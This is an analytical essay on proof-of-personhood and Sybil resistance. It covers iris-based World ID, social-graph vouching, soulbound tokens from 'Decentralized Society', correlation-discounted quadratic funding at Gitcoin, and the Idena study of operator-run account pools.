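# Social-Graph Identity and Biometric Proof of Personhood in the Work of Weyl, Ohlhaver, Buterin and Tang

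## Before 2022: fake accounts and two ways to prove a person is real

Many online services need to know whether a human is behind an account and whether the same human already has another one. Capable AI has made both harder to find out, since a program can now write, talk and appear on video much as a person does. Biometric systems measure the body, for example the iris, and give each person a single credential. Social systems use the social graph, the network of relationships among people or accounts, and accept someone as real because others vouch for them. Which approach should services mainly rely on when votes, money or a public voice depend on the answer?

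Four writers have done much to make the case for the social approach. Glen Weyl is an economist who has long worked at Microsoft Research. Puja Ohlhaver is a lawyer who wrote *Decentralized Society* (2022) with Weyl and Vitalik Buterin. The paper proposed soulbound tokens, which are non-transferable records of a person's memberships, credentials and commitments. Buterin co-founded the blockchain Ethereum and prefers combining the social graph with biometrics to relying on either alone. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, wrote the 2024 book *Plurality* with Weyl and many contributors.

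### The Sybil attack

Suppose a club of 900 members votes online on how to spend its savings, and anyone with an email address can register. One person who opens 1,000 accounts outvotes everybody else. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack, in which one actor runs many accounts that pass for different people.

Weyl and Buterin had both worked on voting and funding rules that increase the gain from fake accounts. Under quadratic voting, *n* votes cost *n*² credits, so one person with 100 credits can buy 10 votes. By spreading the same credits over 100 accounts, that person could buy 100 votes. In *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, a review of projects that try to prevent Sybil attacks, Siddarth, Ivliev, Siri and colleagues (2020) pointed out that rules like this need such a defence before anyone can use them on an open network.

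The familiar defence is the CAPTCHA, a puzzle of distorted letters or pictures that people could solve and programs could not. It was becoming less effective well before today's models. Ford (2020), in *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy*, observed that websites had made their CAPTCHAs so hard that people often struggled with them as much as machines did. Siddarth and colleagues still saw some promise in puzzles that require common sense. On one such test, the best models of the time scored 0.70 to 0.85, against 0.94 for people. Such puzzles no longer keep out current models. CAPTCHAs also never prevented one person from solving many of them.

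The other hurdles mostly involve money or documents. Attackers can buy phone numbers and internet addresses. Buterin (2023) noted in *What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?* that a fee high enough to deter attackers may also shut out poorer users. Government documents work better, but they show the service exactly who the user is, and Siddarth and colleagues cite an estimate that 1.1 billion people have trouble with officially recognised ID.

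Proof of personhood is an attempt to do without any of these. Buterin defines it as a list of public keys with a guarantee that a different human controls each one. (A public key is the half of a cryptographic key pair that can be shared, while the owner keeps the other half private.) A human can put one key on the list but not two, and a bot cannot put any on it.

### World ID: the eye, then the secret

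The best-known biometric system of this kind is World ID, the credential of a project formerly named Worldcoin, which Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded. It launched publicly in 2023, several years after the first social designs, but it is the clearest example of the biometric method.

Buterin described registration as it worked that year. The user installs an app, which creates a key pair, and then visits an Orb, a spherical scanning device, in person. The user looks into its camera and holds up a QR code containing the public key. The Orb checks that a real human is present and converts the image of the iris into a string of bits, called an iris code. Its designers made scans of the same eye produce similar codes, while codes from different eyes differ in far more places. An ordinary cryptographic hash would not work because two scans of the same eye always differ slightly, and even the smallest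 change in input scrambles the hash's whole output. The system compares the new code with all earlier ones. If none is close, the Orb signs its approval and the user is registered.

Comparing a newcomer with everyone already enrolled is much harder than unlocking a phone, where the device compares one face or finger with one stored template. Ford considers a database of a billion people, the scale of Aadhaar, India's national ID system. He calculates that with a false-match rate of 1 in 100,000, a single iris would match about 10,000 strangers. Aadhaar therefore takes both irises and all ten fingerprints.

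Once the registration is through, the eye plays no further part. In the simplified scheme that Buterin (2025), in *Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?*, sets out, the user's phone holds a secret value *s*, and a public registry holds its hash, H(*s*). Here H is an ordinary cryptographic hash, which nobody can feasibly run backwards, so H(*s*) does not give *s* away. To log in to an application, the phone computes another hash, H(*s*, app), from the secret and the application's name. That becomes the user's identifier there. Along with it goes a zero-knowledge proof, which is a cryptographic proof that a statement is true which reveals nothing else. In this case the statement is:

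*There is a secret s such that H(s) is in the registry, and this identifier equals H(s, app).*

The application's operator can check the proof but cannot tell which registry entry it refers to. The same secret and the same application always produce the same identifier, so the application recognises a user who comes back for a second account. A different application produces an identifier that looks unrelated, so two companies that pool their records cannot match their users from the identifiers alone. World ID also mixes in a session number, which can keep actions within one application separate.

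All this proves that someone holds a registered secret, but it cannot prove that the holder is still the person the Orb scanned.

### Vouching: BrightID and Circles

Social-graph systems rely on acquaintances, rather than a device like World ID's Orb, to confirm that a person is real. They use attestations, which are signed statements by one party about another, such as "this person studied here". Vouching for someone means attesting that they are real. If several accepted members vouch for a newcomer, the newcomer is probably real too. Some systems penalise members who vouch for a fake account.

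BrightID does this over video. New users join a call, a "verification party", in which everyone verifies everyone else, and the connections go into a graph. Software then scores each account by its position relative to a set of trusted "seed" accounts. An application can run its own copy of the software and pick its own seeds, so two applications may get different results from the same graph. When Siddarth and colleagues looked at BrightID in 2020, only 556 users had a positive score.

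In Circles, an existing user vouches for a new one, and the system records who trusts whom. It issues no general certificate that someone is human, so whether an account is trustworthy depends on who is asking. If Ana trusts Ben and Ben trusts Chloe, Ana has a path to Chloe. Dmitri, who knows none of them, has no path and no reason to accept Chloe, and there is no central list to settle the matter. This works for people who trade with each other, but it is less useful for an election, where everyone has to agree on who may vote.

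### How a trust graph limits fakes

Someone with 1,000 fake accounts can have them all vouch for each other. Why doesn't that work?

*Trust and Social Collateral*, an economics paper on informal lending, gives the example of two people with a direct relationship of strength 2, which lets one borrow up to 2 units from the other. If they also share a friend, tied to one of them with strength 3 and to the other with strength 4, the borrowing limit rises by 3, the strength of the weaker tie, to 5. A path carries only as much as its weakest link, and separate paths add up. In *Intersectional Social Data*, Weyl, Young and Geiger (2019) applied the same reasoning to identity. They treated the trust between two strangers as the most that can flow between them through the whole network at once. Computer scientists call finding this amount the maximum-flow problem.

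Suppose the owner of the 1,000 fakes links them to each other freely but has only three links to honest users. Each of those three links carries one unit of trust, and an account needs one unit to be admitted. All trust starts with honest users, so it can reach the fakes only through those three links. At most three fakes get in, and the limit would be the same with 10,000 fakes. In general, if *k* links connect fakes to honest users, each link carries *c* units, and admission requires *p* units, at most *kc*/*p* fakes get in.

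This ceiling holds only if trust can't be reused. To prevent reuse, Weyl and colleagues have whoever accepts a claim place a lien, or hold, on the credit of the contacts who backed it, and destroy that credit if the claim proves false. But the credit also recovers gradually if no problem turns up, so an attacker who keeps quiet for a while could bring in three more fakes, and later another three. Unless somebody finds the fakes, the ceiling limits only how fast the attacker can add more.

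The defense also depends on the attacker having few links to honest users, and Ford did not believe a real attacker would have so few. He called a large cluster of fakes with only a few such links a "movie-plot" threat. A sensible attacker would instead connect each fake to different honest users and rarely to other fakes. Each new fake then adds links to honest users, so the ceiling rises with the number of fakes. These links are easy to get on social networks, where many people accept any friend request. Charging for them would keep out poorer users but not rich attackers.

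Siddarth and colleagues, who were sympathetic to the social approach, conceded much of this. They reviewed seven projects, four of which relied mainly on networks of people vouching for one another, and found no evidence that such networks hold up against several kinds of attack at once. They added that a democracy can tolerate a few fake accounts as long as their share stays bounded, which makes even an imperfect limit useful.

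### Identity as an intersection of groups

Vouching is better at showing that an account has a person behind it than at showing that the person has no other account. To establish uniqueness, Immorlica, Jackson and Weyl (2019) drew on sociology in *Verifying Identity as a Social Intersection*. They start from the fact that people share even their most "individual" data, such as a date of birth, which their parents know, and that people share different things with different people.

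The idea goes back to the German sociologist Georg Simmel. Spykman, in *The Social Theory of Georg Simmel*, explains it as a system of coordinates in which each group a person belongs to fixes their place in society more exactly. He notes that many people can occupy the same position in nested groups, such as a nation, a class within it and a subdivision of that class. But clubs, scientific societies and business ties cut across each other, so few people, perhaps only one, will belong to exactly the same set. Buterin estimates that singling out one person in the whole world takes only 33 bits of information, or 33 independent yes-or-no facts (2³³ is about 8.6 billion).

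Weyl and colleagues turned this into a test. The organiser of an election asks each registrant to show where they were at 50 of 70 random moments in the past decade, backed by witnesses who were there. Nobody else will have the same trail, so someone who tries to register twice must either repeat it or find witnesses to a different one. They thought this would give away almost nothing, since the organiser learns no name or home address. That seems optimistic, because people sleep for about a third of the time. A registrant would have been in bed, usually at home, at about 23 of the 70 moments, and could leave out only 20.

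danah boyd, who writes the name in lower case, came to the subject from privacy. In a master's thesis at MIT, *FACETED ID/ENTITY* (2002), boyd described how people show only one facet of themselves in each setting, and how digital systems collapse the settings into each other, so that a remark meant for friends may reach an employer. The remedy was to give users the control over their presentation online that they have offline. Plurality's *Identity and Personhood* chapter credits boyd with pioneering the social approach to online identity, though it grants that the thesis was mainly about personal agency. Keeping out fake accounts was a later concern.

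Siddarth and colleagues gathered these ideas under the name "intersectional identity". Every fact about a person is also known to someone else. Different people know different facts, so no single group becomes a chokepoint. There are also far more such facts than identification requires, so losing a few does little harm. Their review came partly out of RadicalxChange, the foundation Weyl started, and they disclosed ties to three of the projects they assessed. They were still frank about how little any of the projects had yet proved.

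### Ford's case for personhood without identity

Bryan Ford, a computer scientist at the technical university EPFL in Lausanne, thought it was a mistake to start from people's identities. Names, nationalities, degrees and connections tell people apart, but in a democracy none of them should decide whether someone has a vote. A refugee may also lose every identity document and every neighbour who could have vouched for them. Ford wanted digital rights to rest on personhood alone, meaning being a living human, regardless of identity or affiliations.

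Ford's deepest objection to vouching, which is unrelated to the number of links, is that friends can attest only to what they have seen. They can attest that someone plays the piano, but they cannot attest that someone has no second account, just as colleagues who have never heard a person play cannot swear that the person doesn't. Ford also thought friends should not have to. Most people keep some side of themselves from some of their friends, and a system that asks those friends to rule out alter egos turns them into informers. Here boyd's facets become an argument against the social graph, because the freedom to be one person at work and another at home also makes a spare account easier to hide.

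Ford's alternative was the pseudonym party, which he and Jacob Strauss first proposed in 2008. Everyone who wants a vote comes to a gathering. The organisers close the entrances at a fixed time, and people then leave one by one, each having one anonymous token scanned on the way out. Anyone present can count the people leaving and compare the total with the published list of tokens. Parties in other towns close their doors at the same moment, so nobody can attend two. People don't show ID and may wear masks. The tokens expire at the next party, so someone who has lost everything can start again by attending.

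Despite the quarrel over identity, the location test of Weyl and colleagues resembles the party, since both rely on a person being in only one place at a time. Unlike the party, the location test also needs a record of the person's past and other people to confirm it.

Ford graded seven approaches on inclusion, equality, security and privacy, and only pseudonym parties passed on all four. The grades are informal, as he admits, and he chose the criteria. The pass for inclusion looks generous, because a single worldwide deadline falls at three in the morning somewhere, people working at that hour have to miss out or let others track their location, and prisoners cannot come at all. His university had already tried to build a system, Personhood.online, around such gatherings. Siddarth and colleagues reported that by 2020 it had been inactive for two years.

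## 2022: soulbound tokens and identity built from memberships

Ford wanted to keep people's memberships and credentials out of deciding who may vote. Two years later, in *Decentralized Society*, Weyl, Ohlhaver and Buterin proposed building identity from both. They posted the paper in May 2022 on SSRN, a repository of working papers, and readers have since downloaded it more than 82,000 times.

Web3 is the set of services that run on blockchains. A web3 account holds assets that its owner can sell, but it shows little about the owner's relationships. Lenders therefore ask for collateral, and in online organisations power goes to whoever holds the most tokens or opens the most accounts. Weyl and colleagues wanted web3 accounts to record relationships too.

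### Souls and their tokens

In the paper, a Soul is an account that holds soulbound tokens (SBTs). Another Soul usually issues them. For example, a university might issue tokens to its graduates, the Ethereum Foundation to developer conference attendees, or a baseball stadium to its longtime fans. People can also issue tokens about themselves, much as they write their own CVs, but a token means more when the other party to the relationship issues it. The holder cannot transfer a token, though the issuer may be able to revoke it. In the basic version, anyone can read the tokens. Weyl and colleagues chose this design because it was easy to build, and did not claim it was the best one.

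A person can have more than one Soul. A Soul needs no legal name, and someone might keep separate ones for family, health, work and politics. Each new Soul starts out empty. If a lender records a loan as a token that the borrower cannot remove, the borrower can open a new Soul to escape the debt, but it will have no degree, job history or record of paid rent to show the next lender. This discourages second accounts where an application rewards a history. In an election with equal ballots, an empty second account counts as much as the first, so the election needs another way to exclude it.

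### Losing a Soul, and selling one

If tokens cannot be transferred, someone who loses the key to a Soul could also lose the credentials it holds, such as a degree. Some wallets already offer "social recovery", in which the owner picks guardians and a majority of them can replace the key. But guardians can die or lose touch with the owner, and those who know each other can collude. Community recovery relies on the owner's memberships instead. The system picks a random subset of the Soul's communities, and a member from each of a qualified majority of them has to consent. These members check that the request is genuine by talking to the owner, meeting in person or confirming a shared secret. If the system picked five communities and required four, a thief would have to fool a member of each of four communities. Weyl and colleagues left the numbers to later research.

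The same mechanism should discourage sales. Suppose Ana sells her Soul for $500. A week later she tells her choir, her employer and her old university that she has lost her key. They approve a new one, and the buyer's key stops working. A buyer who foresees this will not pay much, since Ana cannot prove that she has sold her relationships along with the account.

That argument covers a permanent sale better than a short rental. Someone who wants an account for one afternoon's vote only needs Ana not to interfere that afternoon. Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2024), in *Liquefaction*, built a wallet that can guarantee this. It generates the key inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that outsiders cannot read. Software there signs whatever the rental terms allow and can refuse the owner's requests during the rental. Neither side learns the key, and the blockchain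 shows no direct trace of the deal. Ana already knows the key to her existing Soul, so she could not immediately rent it out this way. But she might report the key lost and use community recovery, asking her communities to approve a new one made inside the wallet. To counter such rentals, applications can demand a proof that one party knows the key outright and can use it without restriction.

Community recovery is also hard to start. It is secure only once a Soul has tokens from many communities, but people have little reason to collect them in a wallet they may not be able to recover. Weyl and colleagues suggest that employers, churches and clubs begin with tokens they can cancel and reissue, since these groups know their members and can check a request by phone.

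### Provenance against deepfakes

Soulbound tokens might also help people judge whether photographs and videos are genuine. A blockchain can show when someone registered a photograph or video. The tokens would add information about who registered it, including that person's memberships and social distance from the people shown. Weyl and colleagues call this social provenance. They expected that neither people nor algorithms would be able to detect fakes reliably by inspection, so viewers would have to rely on the source.

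They also claimed that deepfakes would be easy to identify because they come from outside any social context. That would be true only if most genuine recordings carried attestations. Until they do, a bystander's real video and an anonymous forgery will both lack them. Weyl and colleagues also wanted readers to doubt a "hit piece" that nobody in the target's communities attests to. This could lead readers to doubt honest exposés too, since a corrupt official's colleagues may be the least willing to vouch for one.

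### The case against proof of personhood

Weyl and colleagues gave two reasons for not building on proof of personhood. A credential that shows only that its holder is a unique human suits only applications that treat all humans alike, whereas a lender or an employer needs to know how people differ. They also argued that such a credential does not keep attackers out. Suppose 3,000 people take part in an online vote, in a country where millions have never registered for the personhood service. An attacker can pay 3,001 of those millions, each a real and unique person, to register and vote as told. They thought such recruits would cost only slightly more than bots, and that an attacker could always find them unless most people on the planet had registered and were taking part.

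The first objection is mostly a disagreement about purpose. Elections and universal basic income do treat everyone alike, but Weyl and colleagues say they do not share the ambition of building a global version of either. The objection about recruits is more damaging, but it applies to Souls too. People with long histories would probably charge more because they have more to lose. But an attacker who hired them from unrelated walks of life would produce the kind of diverse support that the paper proposes to reward.

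Weyl and colleagues still accept personhood tokens as one of several defences for DAOs, which are online organisations that vote through code on a blockchain. A DAO could also withhold votes from Souls that look like bots, or give more votes to holders of degrees and licences. They consider correlation discounting the most promising defence. It gives less combined weight to people who share many affiliations, and they work it out for quadratic funding.

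### Quadratic funding and correlated donors

In quadratic funding, sponsors provide a pool of money that tops up small donations. If donors give *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on, a project's match is

*match* = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … + √*c*ₙ)² − (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ)

A project that receives 1 each from three people gets a match of (1 + 1 + 1)² − 3 = 6, while a project that receives 3 from one person gets no match. Each pair of donors adds twice the square root of the product of their gifts to the match, so the three pairs here add 2 each. The organisers then scale all the matches to fit the pool, so a larger match for one project leaves less for the others.

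The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of donors, and so does the reward for adding fake donors. Ten fake accounts that give $1 each draw a match of 10² − 10 = $90. (The paper's example, a $99 match on $1 from ten people, does not fit its formula, which gives $9 if they gave $1 in total and $90 if they gave $1 each.) Quadratic voting also rewards splitting. Under it, an attacker who splits tokens among many wallets could match all the honest votes at Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange, for an average of $74,900, according to *Concave is the New Linear* (2026). That is 4,039 times less than under one token, one vote. The same money in a single wallet would buy 1/259 of the required voting power.

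Real people can have a similar effect without any fraud. Weyl and colleagues note that if most citizens of China gave $1 to one cause, that cause would absorb the whole pool. They propose treating people who already cooperate as partly one donor. If two of the three donors above are co-workers, "cluster matching" puts their gifts under one square root, and the match falls to (√2 + 1)² − 3 ≈ 2.83. If the organisers recognise the ten fake accounts as one actor, the match is (√10)² − 10 = 0.

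Most people belong to more than one group, so the general formula divides each donation equally among the donor's groups. This creates a loophole for a donor who gives 1 and belongs to four groups that contain no other donors. The formula credits each group with ¼, whose square root is ½. The four halves add up to 2, which squared is 4, so one person acting alone draws a match of 3, compared with zero under the original rule.

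Pairwise matching, which Buterin had suggested in 2019, needs no list of memberships. It infers coordination from the donations themselves: two donors who keep funding the same projects probably belong together. If they give *a* and *b* to a project, the pair adds

2*M*√(*ab*) / (*M* + *s*)

to its match. Here *M* is a limit the organisers set, and *s* measures how much the two have funded in common, by adding up √(*ab*) over all projects. However much they give, the pair can never draw more than 2*M* in total. Ten fakes form 45 pairs, so even if nobody recognises them they cannot take more than 90*M*. With *M* = 1, if each gives 100 to a sham project, they draw about 89, against 9,000 under the original rule. But the limit applies to each pair, and the attacker can add accounts. A hundred fakes could draw up to 9,900*M*, so organisers still need some way to keep them out.

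### Gitcoin's trials

In *Designing Pluralistic Mechanisms for Quadratic Funding*, Miller, Weyl and Erichsen (2023) re-examined the formulas. They found that the proof that quadratic funding is optimal assumes isolated, self-interested donors and fails even when ordinary people coordinate weakly. Cluster and pairwise matching both fell short of their definition of collusion resistance. A further formula from the 2022 paper, which gives well-connected donors less weight, could use up a donation without adding to the project's funding. They proposed a new version called connection-oriented cluster matching.

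Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform for open-source software and other public goods, tried the idea with real money. Its *WTF is Cluster Matching QF* describes a company that tells four employees to donate to a project that benefits it. All four are real, distinct people, so a personhood check would not stop them. Under ordinary quadratic funding, their project ties for the largest share of the pool. When the four count as one cluster, their project gets no more than a project with a single donor. A project whose four donors come from two clusters then gets the most.

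Soulbound tokens played no part in forming these clusters. Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025), in *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, report that Gitcoin considered two sources of public attestations, one for event attendance and one for membership of organisations. Only about 20% of its donors had published any, so Gitcoin had to guess people's groups from their donations. One scheme grouped donors who had supported exactly the same set of projects, but conspirators could defeat it by each adding small gifts to a different set of other projects. With 20 projects there are over a million possible sets.

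The designers then treated each project as a group whose members were its donors. Their first formula guaranteed that a group's match would grow more slowly than its donations. In practice, the groups overlapped so much that nearly every donation lost weight and the money was spread almost evenly, so the designers gave up the guarantee. For each pair of groups, the new formula raises a project's match only if some of its donors belong to the first group but not the second, and others belong to the second but not the first.

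After Gitcoin introduced the mechanism in late 2023, organisers chose it, or a blend of it and the old rule, in 32 of 38 rounds. Those 32 rounds distributed about $4 million of the $4.5 million total. Miller and colleagues interviewed eight volunteer round managers, who all thought the mechanism distributed money better than the old rule. Half worried that it gave people less reason to take part, and one pointed out that it penalised donors who had reached the same conclusion independently. In simulations with 25 donors, it produced at least as much total benefit as the old rule. The evidence is favourable but thin, and one of the researchers worked part-time at Gitcoin during some of the research. The evidence also does not measure how well the mechanism stops fake accounts, though that was not the mechanism's main purpose.

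For that, Gitcoin used a separate model that compared each wallet's transaction history with those of known humans and Sybils. According to Gitcoin's *[PASSED] GG20 Program Round Matching Results*, in spring 2024 the model flagged 42.39% of participating wallets as very likely fake, and Gitcoin excluded them from matching. Gitcoin acknowledged that the model sometimes misclassified new users as fake.

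Several teams complained about the results. One had the most donors in its category, 689, and raised the most money, but came second in matching. Another received one of the lowest matches relative to donations, even though over 80% of its donors had passed the model. Gitcoin suggested that this project's supporters might have chosen too narrow a range of projects. A designer of the mechanism explained that it gives less influence to people who donate to only one project, so a campaign that brings in newcomers may gain little. This is sensible when the newcomers are fake, but it also penalises real communities for being new to the platform.

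### Privacy and gaming

Weyl and colleagues anticipate much of the criticism of soulbound tokens. They concede that putting everyone's tokens on a public blockchain would reveal too much for many uses, and that outsiders could easily link a person's separate Souls. The simplest fix is to store the data elsewhere and put only its hash on the blockchain, so that the holder decides when to reveal it. With zero-knowledge proofs, a person could show, without giving their name, that they are an adult Canadian citizen with an economics degree who has not yet claimed an account.

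They also describe a proof that convinces only one recipient. Amma proves to Bob that she either holds certain tokens or has Bob's key. Bob knows he did not make the proof, so Amma must hold the tokens. If he forwards it to Cuifen, it does not convince her, because Bob could have made it.

These methods can protect a diploma, but correlation discounting requires people to reveal what they have in common. A donor who can hide a shared employer has a reason to do so, because the donation then counts for more. Weyl and colleagues recognise this conflict, and argue that credentials revealed only when the holder chooses would not support most of the applications they propose. They suggest that software could force records of unpaid loans and bad reviews into the holder's private data, so that a proof that left one out would have a visible gap.

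People could also buy tokens they had not earned. Dishonest conference organizers could sell proof of attendance, and with enough bribes a bot could collect the tokens it needed to look like a person with real social ties. Weyl and colleagues consider whether the incentives might balance, since people want tokens to gain influence within a community but want to avoid them to look independent elsewhere. They conclude that it would be naive to count on this.

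To limit gaming, "Decentralized Society" mainly proposes starting with communities whose members meet repeatedly, such as workplaces and churches, because these can spot impostors and revoke their tokens. Attendees at an event could attest to one another, so that a briber would have to pay many people instead of one organiser. Cryptography could prevent people who take a bribe from proving that they did what the briber asked, which would leave the briber little reason to pay. The paper also suggests rewarding whistleblowers and using donations to measure correlation between participants, as Gitcoin later did. It acknowledges that gaming remains a significant problem and one of the most important subjects for future research.

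### Redlining and the "acceptably non-dystopian" test

Redlining means refusing loans or services to whole neighbourhoods or social groups. Once software can read people's memberships, it can do this automatically. Weyl and colleagues raise this danger, and reply that tokens would make discrimination more transparent than it is today and so easier to contest. Their proposal for protecting privacy weakens this reply. They suggest a joint computation in which applicants do not reveal who they are and the verifier does not reveal its test, so a rejected applicant could not see whether the test was discriminatory.

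More broadly, they argue that the system only has to be better than the available alternatives, not perfect, to be "acceptably non-dystopian". The alternatives they mainly have in mind are internet platforms that watch and manipulate their users, and a crypto economy that concentrates power among the rich.

White (2022), in *Is "acceptably non-dystopian" self-sovereign identity even possible?*, called this standard "an awfully low bar". White, a software engineer who writes critically about crypto, was most worried by negative attestations, which are records that the holder would rather hide. White considered a token for a debt relatively benign, since the borrower agrees to it when taking the loan. But on a podcast that June, Buterin had also mentioned criminal records. Checking these now takes time and money, so White had been asked for such checks only for a job and for volunteer work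 with children. If the proof became quick and cheap, any club, conference or game could demand it, and people with convictions would be shut out of far more of ordinary life.

Police forces would also have to issue such tokens without the holder's consent. White warned that if recipients cannot refuse or remove tokens, abusers could permanently attach a home address or intimate images to someone's account. White also doubted that ordinary people could keep such sensitive records safe. Community recovery would help someone who had lost a key, but a thief could already have read their medical history.

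Whether Souls are an improvement depends on what they are compared with. White compared them with verifiable credentials, a standard for digital certificates that the holder accepts and stores off the blockchain, and found the credentials at least preferable. For criminal records, the alternative is the present system, where the inconvenience of looking them up gives people some protection. Weyl and colleagues grant that the same features enable both the benefits and the harms of their system. Their defence is good enough for experiments with tokens that people choose to accept, such as proof of a degree or of attending a conference, but much weaker for records that others impose. The paper's plans for lending and for correlation discounting also depend on information that people would often prefer to hide.

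## 2023 to early 2024: iris scans, vouching and bought accounts compared

Worldcoin, the project behind World ID, launched in July 2023 and gave free tokens to people who let an Orb scan their eyes. Buterin reviewed it that month in *What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?* A year earlier, he, Weyl and Ohlhaver had argued against building on proof of personhood, but he was now willing to combine it, including the Orb, with other methods.

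### Buterin's comparison

Buterin saw four main risks in Worldcoin's design: privacy, accessibility, centralization and security. Anyone who can scan a person's iris, secretly or by force, can compare it with the stored iris codes and learn whether that person has signed up. The codes might also reveal sex, ethnicity or some medical conditions, though Buterin thought street cameras revealed far more. Access was poor because only a few hundred Orbs existed. Outsiders could not confirm that an Orb had no backdoor, and a dishonest manufacturer could create any number of fake identities. Thieves could hack phones, governments could force citizens to register under a government-held key, and someone might eventually 3D-print a fake person that could fool the Orb.

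To limit the damage from a bad Orb, he wanted each World ID to include a private record of the Orb that issued it. The holder could prove which Orb that was on request, so applications could reject every ID from an Orb that turned out to be compromised.

Buterin compared special hardware like the Orb with social graphs and with biometrics on ordinary phones. In Proof of Humanity, which uses phones, applicants upload a video of themselves and pay a deposit. An existing member vouches for them, and other members can challenge the video before an online court.

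| Buterin's ratings, 2023 | Privacy | Ease of access and growth | Decentralization | Resistance to fake people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social graph | Low | Fairly low | Fairly high | High, if done well |
| Biometrics, ordinary hardware | Fairly low | High | Fairly high | Low |
| Biometrics, special hardware | Fairly high | Medium | Fairly low | Medium |

Social graphs get the lowest rating for privacy even though they collect no biometric data. Vouching shows who knows whom, and relationships are harder to hide from software that has to analyse them. Newcomers also need to know someone already in the graph, so whole regions may be left out. Wealthy people with many contacts could gain several identities, whereas an iris scan allows only one per person. Buterin also expected most people to be too lazy to report who is real. The system might then come to rely on governments to do it, which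 would make it a more roundabout form of state ID.

He still largely accepted the case for social graphs. They need no special hardware and avoid a permanent race against people who build better fakes. They can also give a score instead of a yes or no, so a mistake is less likely to exclude someone completely.

The table has no column for real people who hand over their accounts, although Buterin discussed them at length. The Worldcoin and Proof of Humanity teams told him they were not yet seeing significant deepfake attacks. Attackers found it cheap and easy to hire low-wage workers to sign up on their behalf.

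Buterin proposed a hybrid in which biometric IDs would seed a social graph, and the graph would take over more of the verification as its algorithms improved. A graph that starts with a few hundred friends of the founders will miss much of the world, but he thought one that starts with tens of millions of biometric ID holders could work. This plan depends heavily on who controls the starting accounts, because the limit on fakes in a trust graph holds only if trust starts with honest users. An attacker who had bought 1% of ten million starting accounts would have 100,000 sources of trust before the graph admitted anyone.

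BrightID's developers replied to Buterin point by point. They agreed that finding a first contact was their main challenge, and had noticed that most users weren't interested in verifying anyone else. Aura, a method they were then testing, leaves verification to specialists called players. A player may ask newcomers to connect to people they know, to make sure that no other player has already verified them under a different account. More senior specialists can cut off whole regions of the graph that look suspicious. If 1% of users took part in Aura and 1% of those were senior, the software would need to analyse only a million accounts in a system of ten billion. Aura may well catch more fakes, but its players' role is closer to an Orb operator's than to a friend's.

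The developers also asked what happens when someone steals an iris scan. If a new registration always cancels the old one, a thief with a good enough copy could keep taking the account back. Otherwise, someone has to settle the dispute over who owns the account.

### Idena's puzzles and pools

The best evidence on hired accounts comes from Idena, a blockchain meant to give each verified person one vote and an equal reward. *Compressed to 0*, published in early 2024 by Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, describes what happened there between August 2019 and May 2022. Nikulin is a founder of Idena, and he and Berman held its tokens. Ohlhaver held none and took no payment. If anything, their tokens gave Nikulin and Berman a reason to play down the findings.

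Every one to three weeks, all members logged in at the same hour and had two minutes to solve six puzzles. Each puzzle was a set of photographs that told a story in one order but not in another. Because everyone had to solve them at once, this worked like an online version of Ford's pseudonym party. Ohlhaver and colleagues estimated from anecdotes that a few unusually quick people could keep two accounts, or very rarely three. Bots did not pass the test during those years.

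Idena also made accounts hard to sell. It locked 20% of each account's earnings as a stake, which the holder of the key could withdraw only by closing the account. A seller who kept a copy of the key could therefore take the buyer's money, then close the account and withdraw the stake. The buyer would also have had to solve puzzles every few weeks to keep the account.

Some operators avoided both problems by keeping the keys and paying other people to solve the puzzles. These operators were puppeteers, meaning they controlled accounts that other real people had verified. An account earned between $1.60 and $98 per period, with a median of $14, for about 15 minutes of a person's time. Median wages were about $2.18 an hour in Russia and $0.72 in Indonesia, where two of the largest operators worked. At those wages, an operator could keep roughly $4 to $55 for each hour of someone's work.

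Idena's team first noticed many accounts sending their earnings to the same wallet at the same moment. The money then went to exchanges and never came back. Later, modified copies of Idena's software appeared that hid the key from the person solving the puzzles. In December 2020 a Russian operator told the team about a "human pool" of more than 500 paid participants. The team added watermarks with Idena's web address to the puzzles, hoping participants would find out what they were part of, but this had little effect.

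In March 2021 Idena gave the pools a reason to come into the open. Until then, every account needed its own node, a computer that runs the blockchain's software, to earn all its rewards. Now accounts could delegate to a pool that ran a single node for all of them and had a single vote. Suppose an account earns *c* from puzzles and *m* from its node, while the solver's time costs *t* and a node costs *n*. The profit of a pool with *a* accounts went from

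*a*(*c* + *m* − *t* − *n*) to *a*(*c* + *m* − *t*) − *n*

so a pool of 100 accounts saved the cost of 99 nodes. Pools with more than 15 accounts grew from 22% of all accounts in June 2021 to 61% in May 2022. Accounts outside any pool fell from 62% to 27%.

Ohlhaver and colleagues examined all 31 pools that had ever had more than 100 accounts. Operators no longer needed anyone's key to run a pool, so the researchers looked for signs that operators had the keys anyway. They found accounts that joined or closed within moments of each other. Many accounts also transferred money earned before they joined, and transferred their stakes when they closed. All 31 pools showed signs of shared keys, though two fitted the pattern only partly. Transfers between pools revealed that some had common owners, which left 23 distinct entities.

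In May 2022 these 23 entities controlled at least 40% of Idena's accounts and about 48% of its rewards. Three of them, a Russian operator, an Indonesian operator and a network of unknown origin, had about 19% of all accounts and 24% of rewards. The study found that they held 24%, 10% and 13%, respectively, of the accounts in the 31 pools, or 47% in total.

The pools had far less power over votes. Each pool counted as one voter, so all the pools with more than 15 accounts together had about 2.4% of the votes, while accounts outside pools had 89%. This crude form of correlation discounting worked, but the pools had revealed themselves to save money on nodes and accepted the loss of votes in exchange. An operator who wanted the votes would have had good reason to stay hidden.

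### Puppets or employees?

The transactions are strong evidence that operators held the keys, but weaker evidence that the people behind the accounts were puppets. The study's stricter definition of a puppet is someone who doesn't know about their keys or doesn't understand what the keys are for, and who cannot hold the operator to account. A cooperative whose members trusted a manager with their keys could produce much the same transactions.

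Ohlhaver and colleagues rely partly on the absence of advertisements and complaints. Nobody advertised a service for looking after keys, and they knew of no participants who sued or complained on Idena's forums about an operator who had failed to pay. But people who earned cash locally may never have visited those forums. Operators with about 14% of the accounts did confirm that they paid participants. An Egyptian operator posted a video of children taking part, though it is unclear whether anyone paid them or whether they thought it was a game.

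This distinction has limited importance for a vote or a basic income, because the operator has the same control over a willing employee's account as over a deceived person's. The 40% figure may also be too low, because the researchers did not check another 84 pools for shared keys. These pools each had more than 15 accounts and together held 21.5% of all accounts, and their wallets had similarly low balances.

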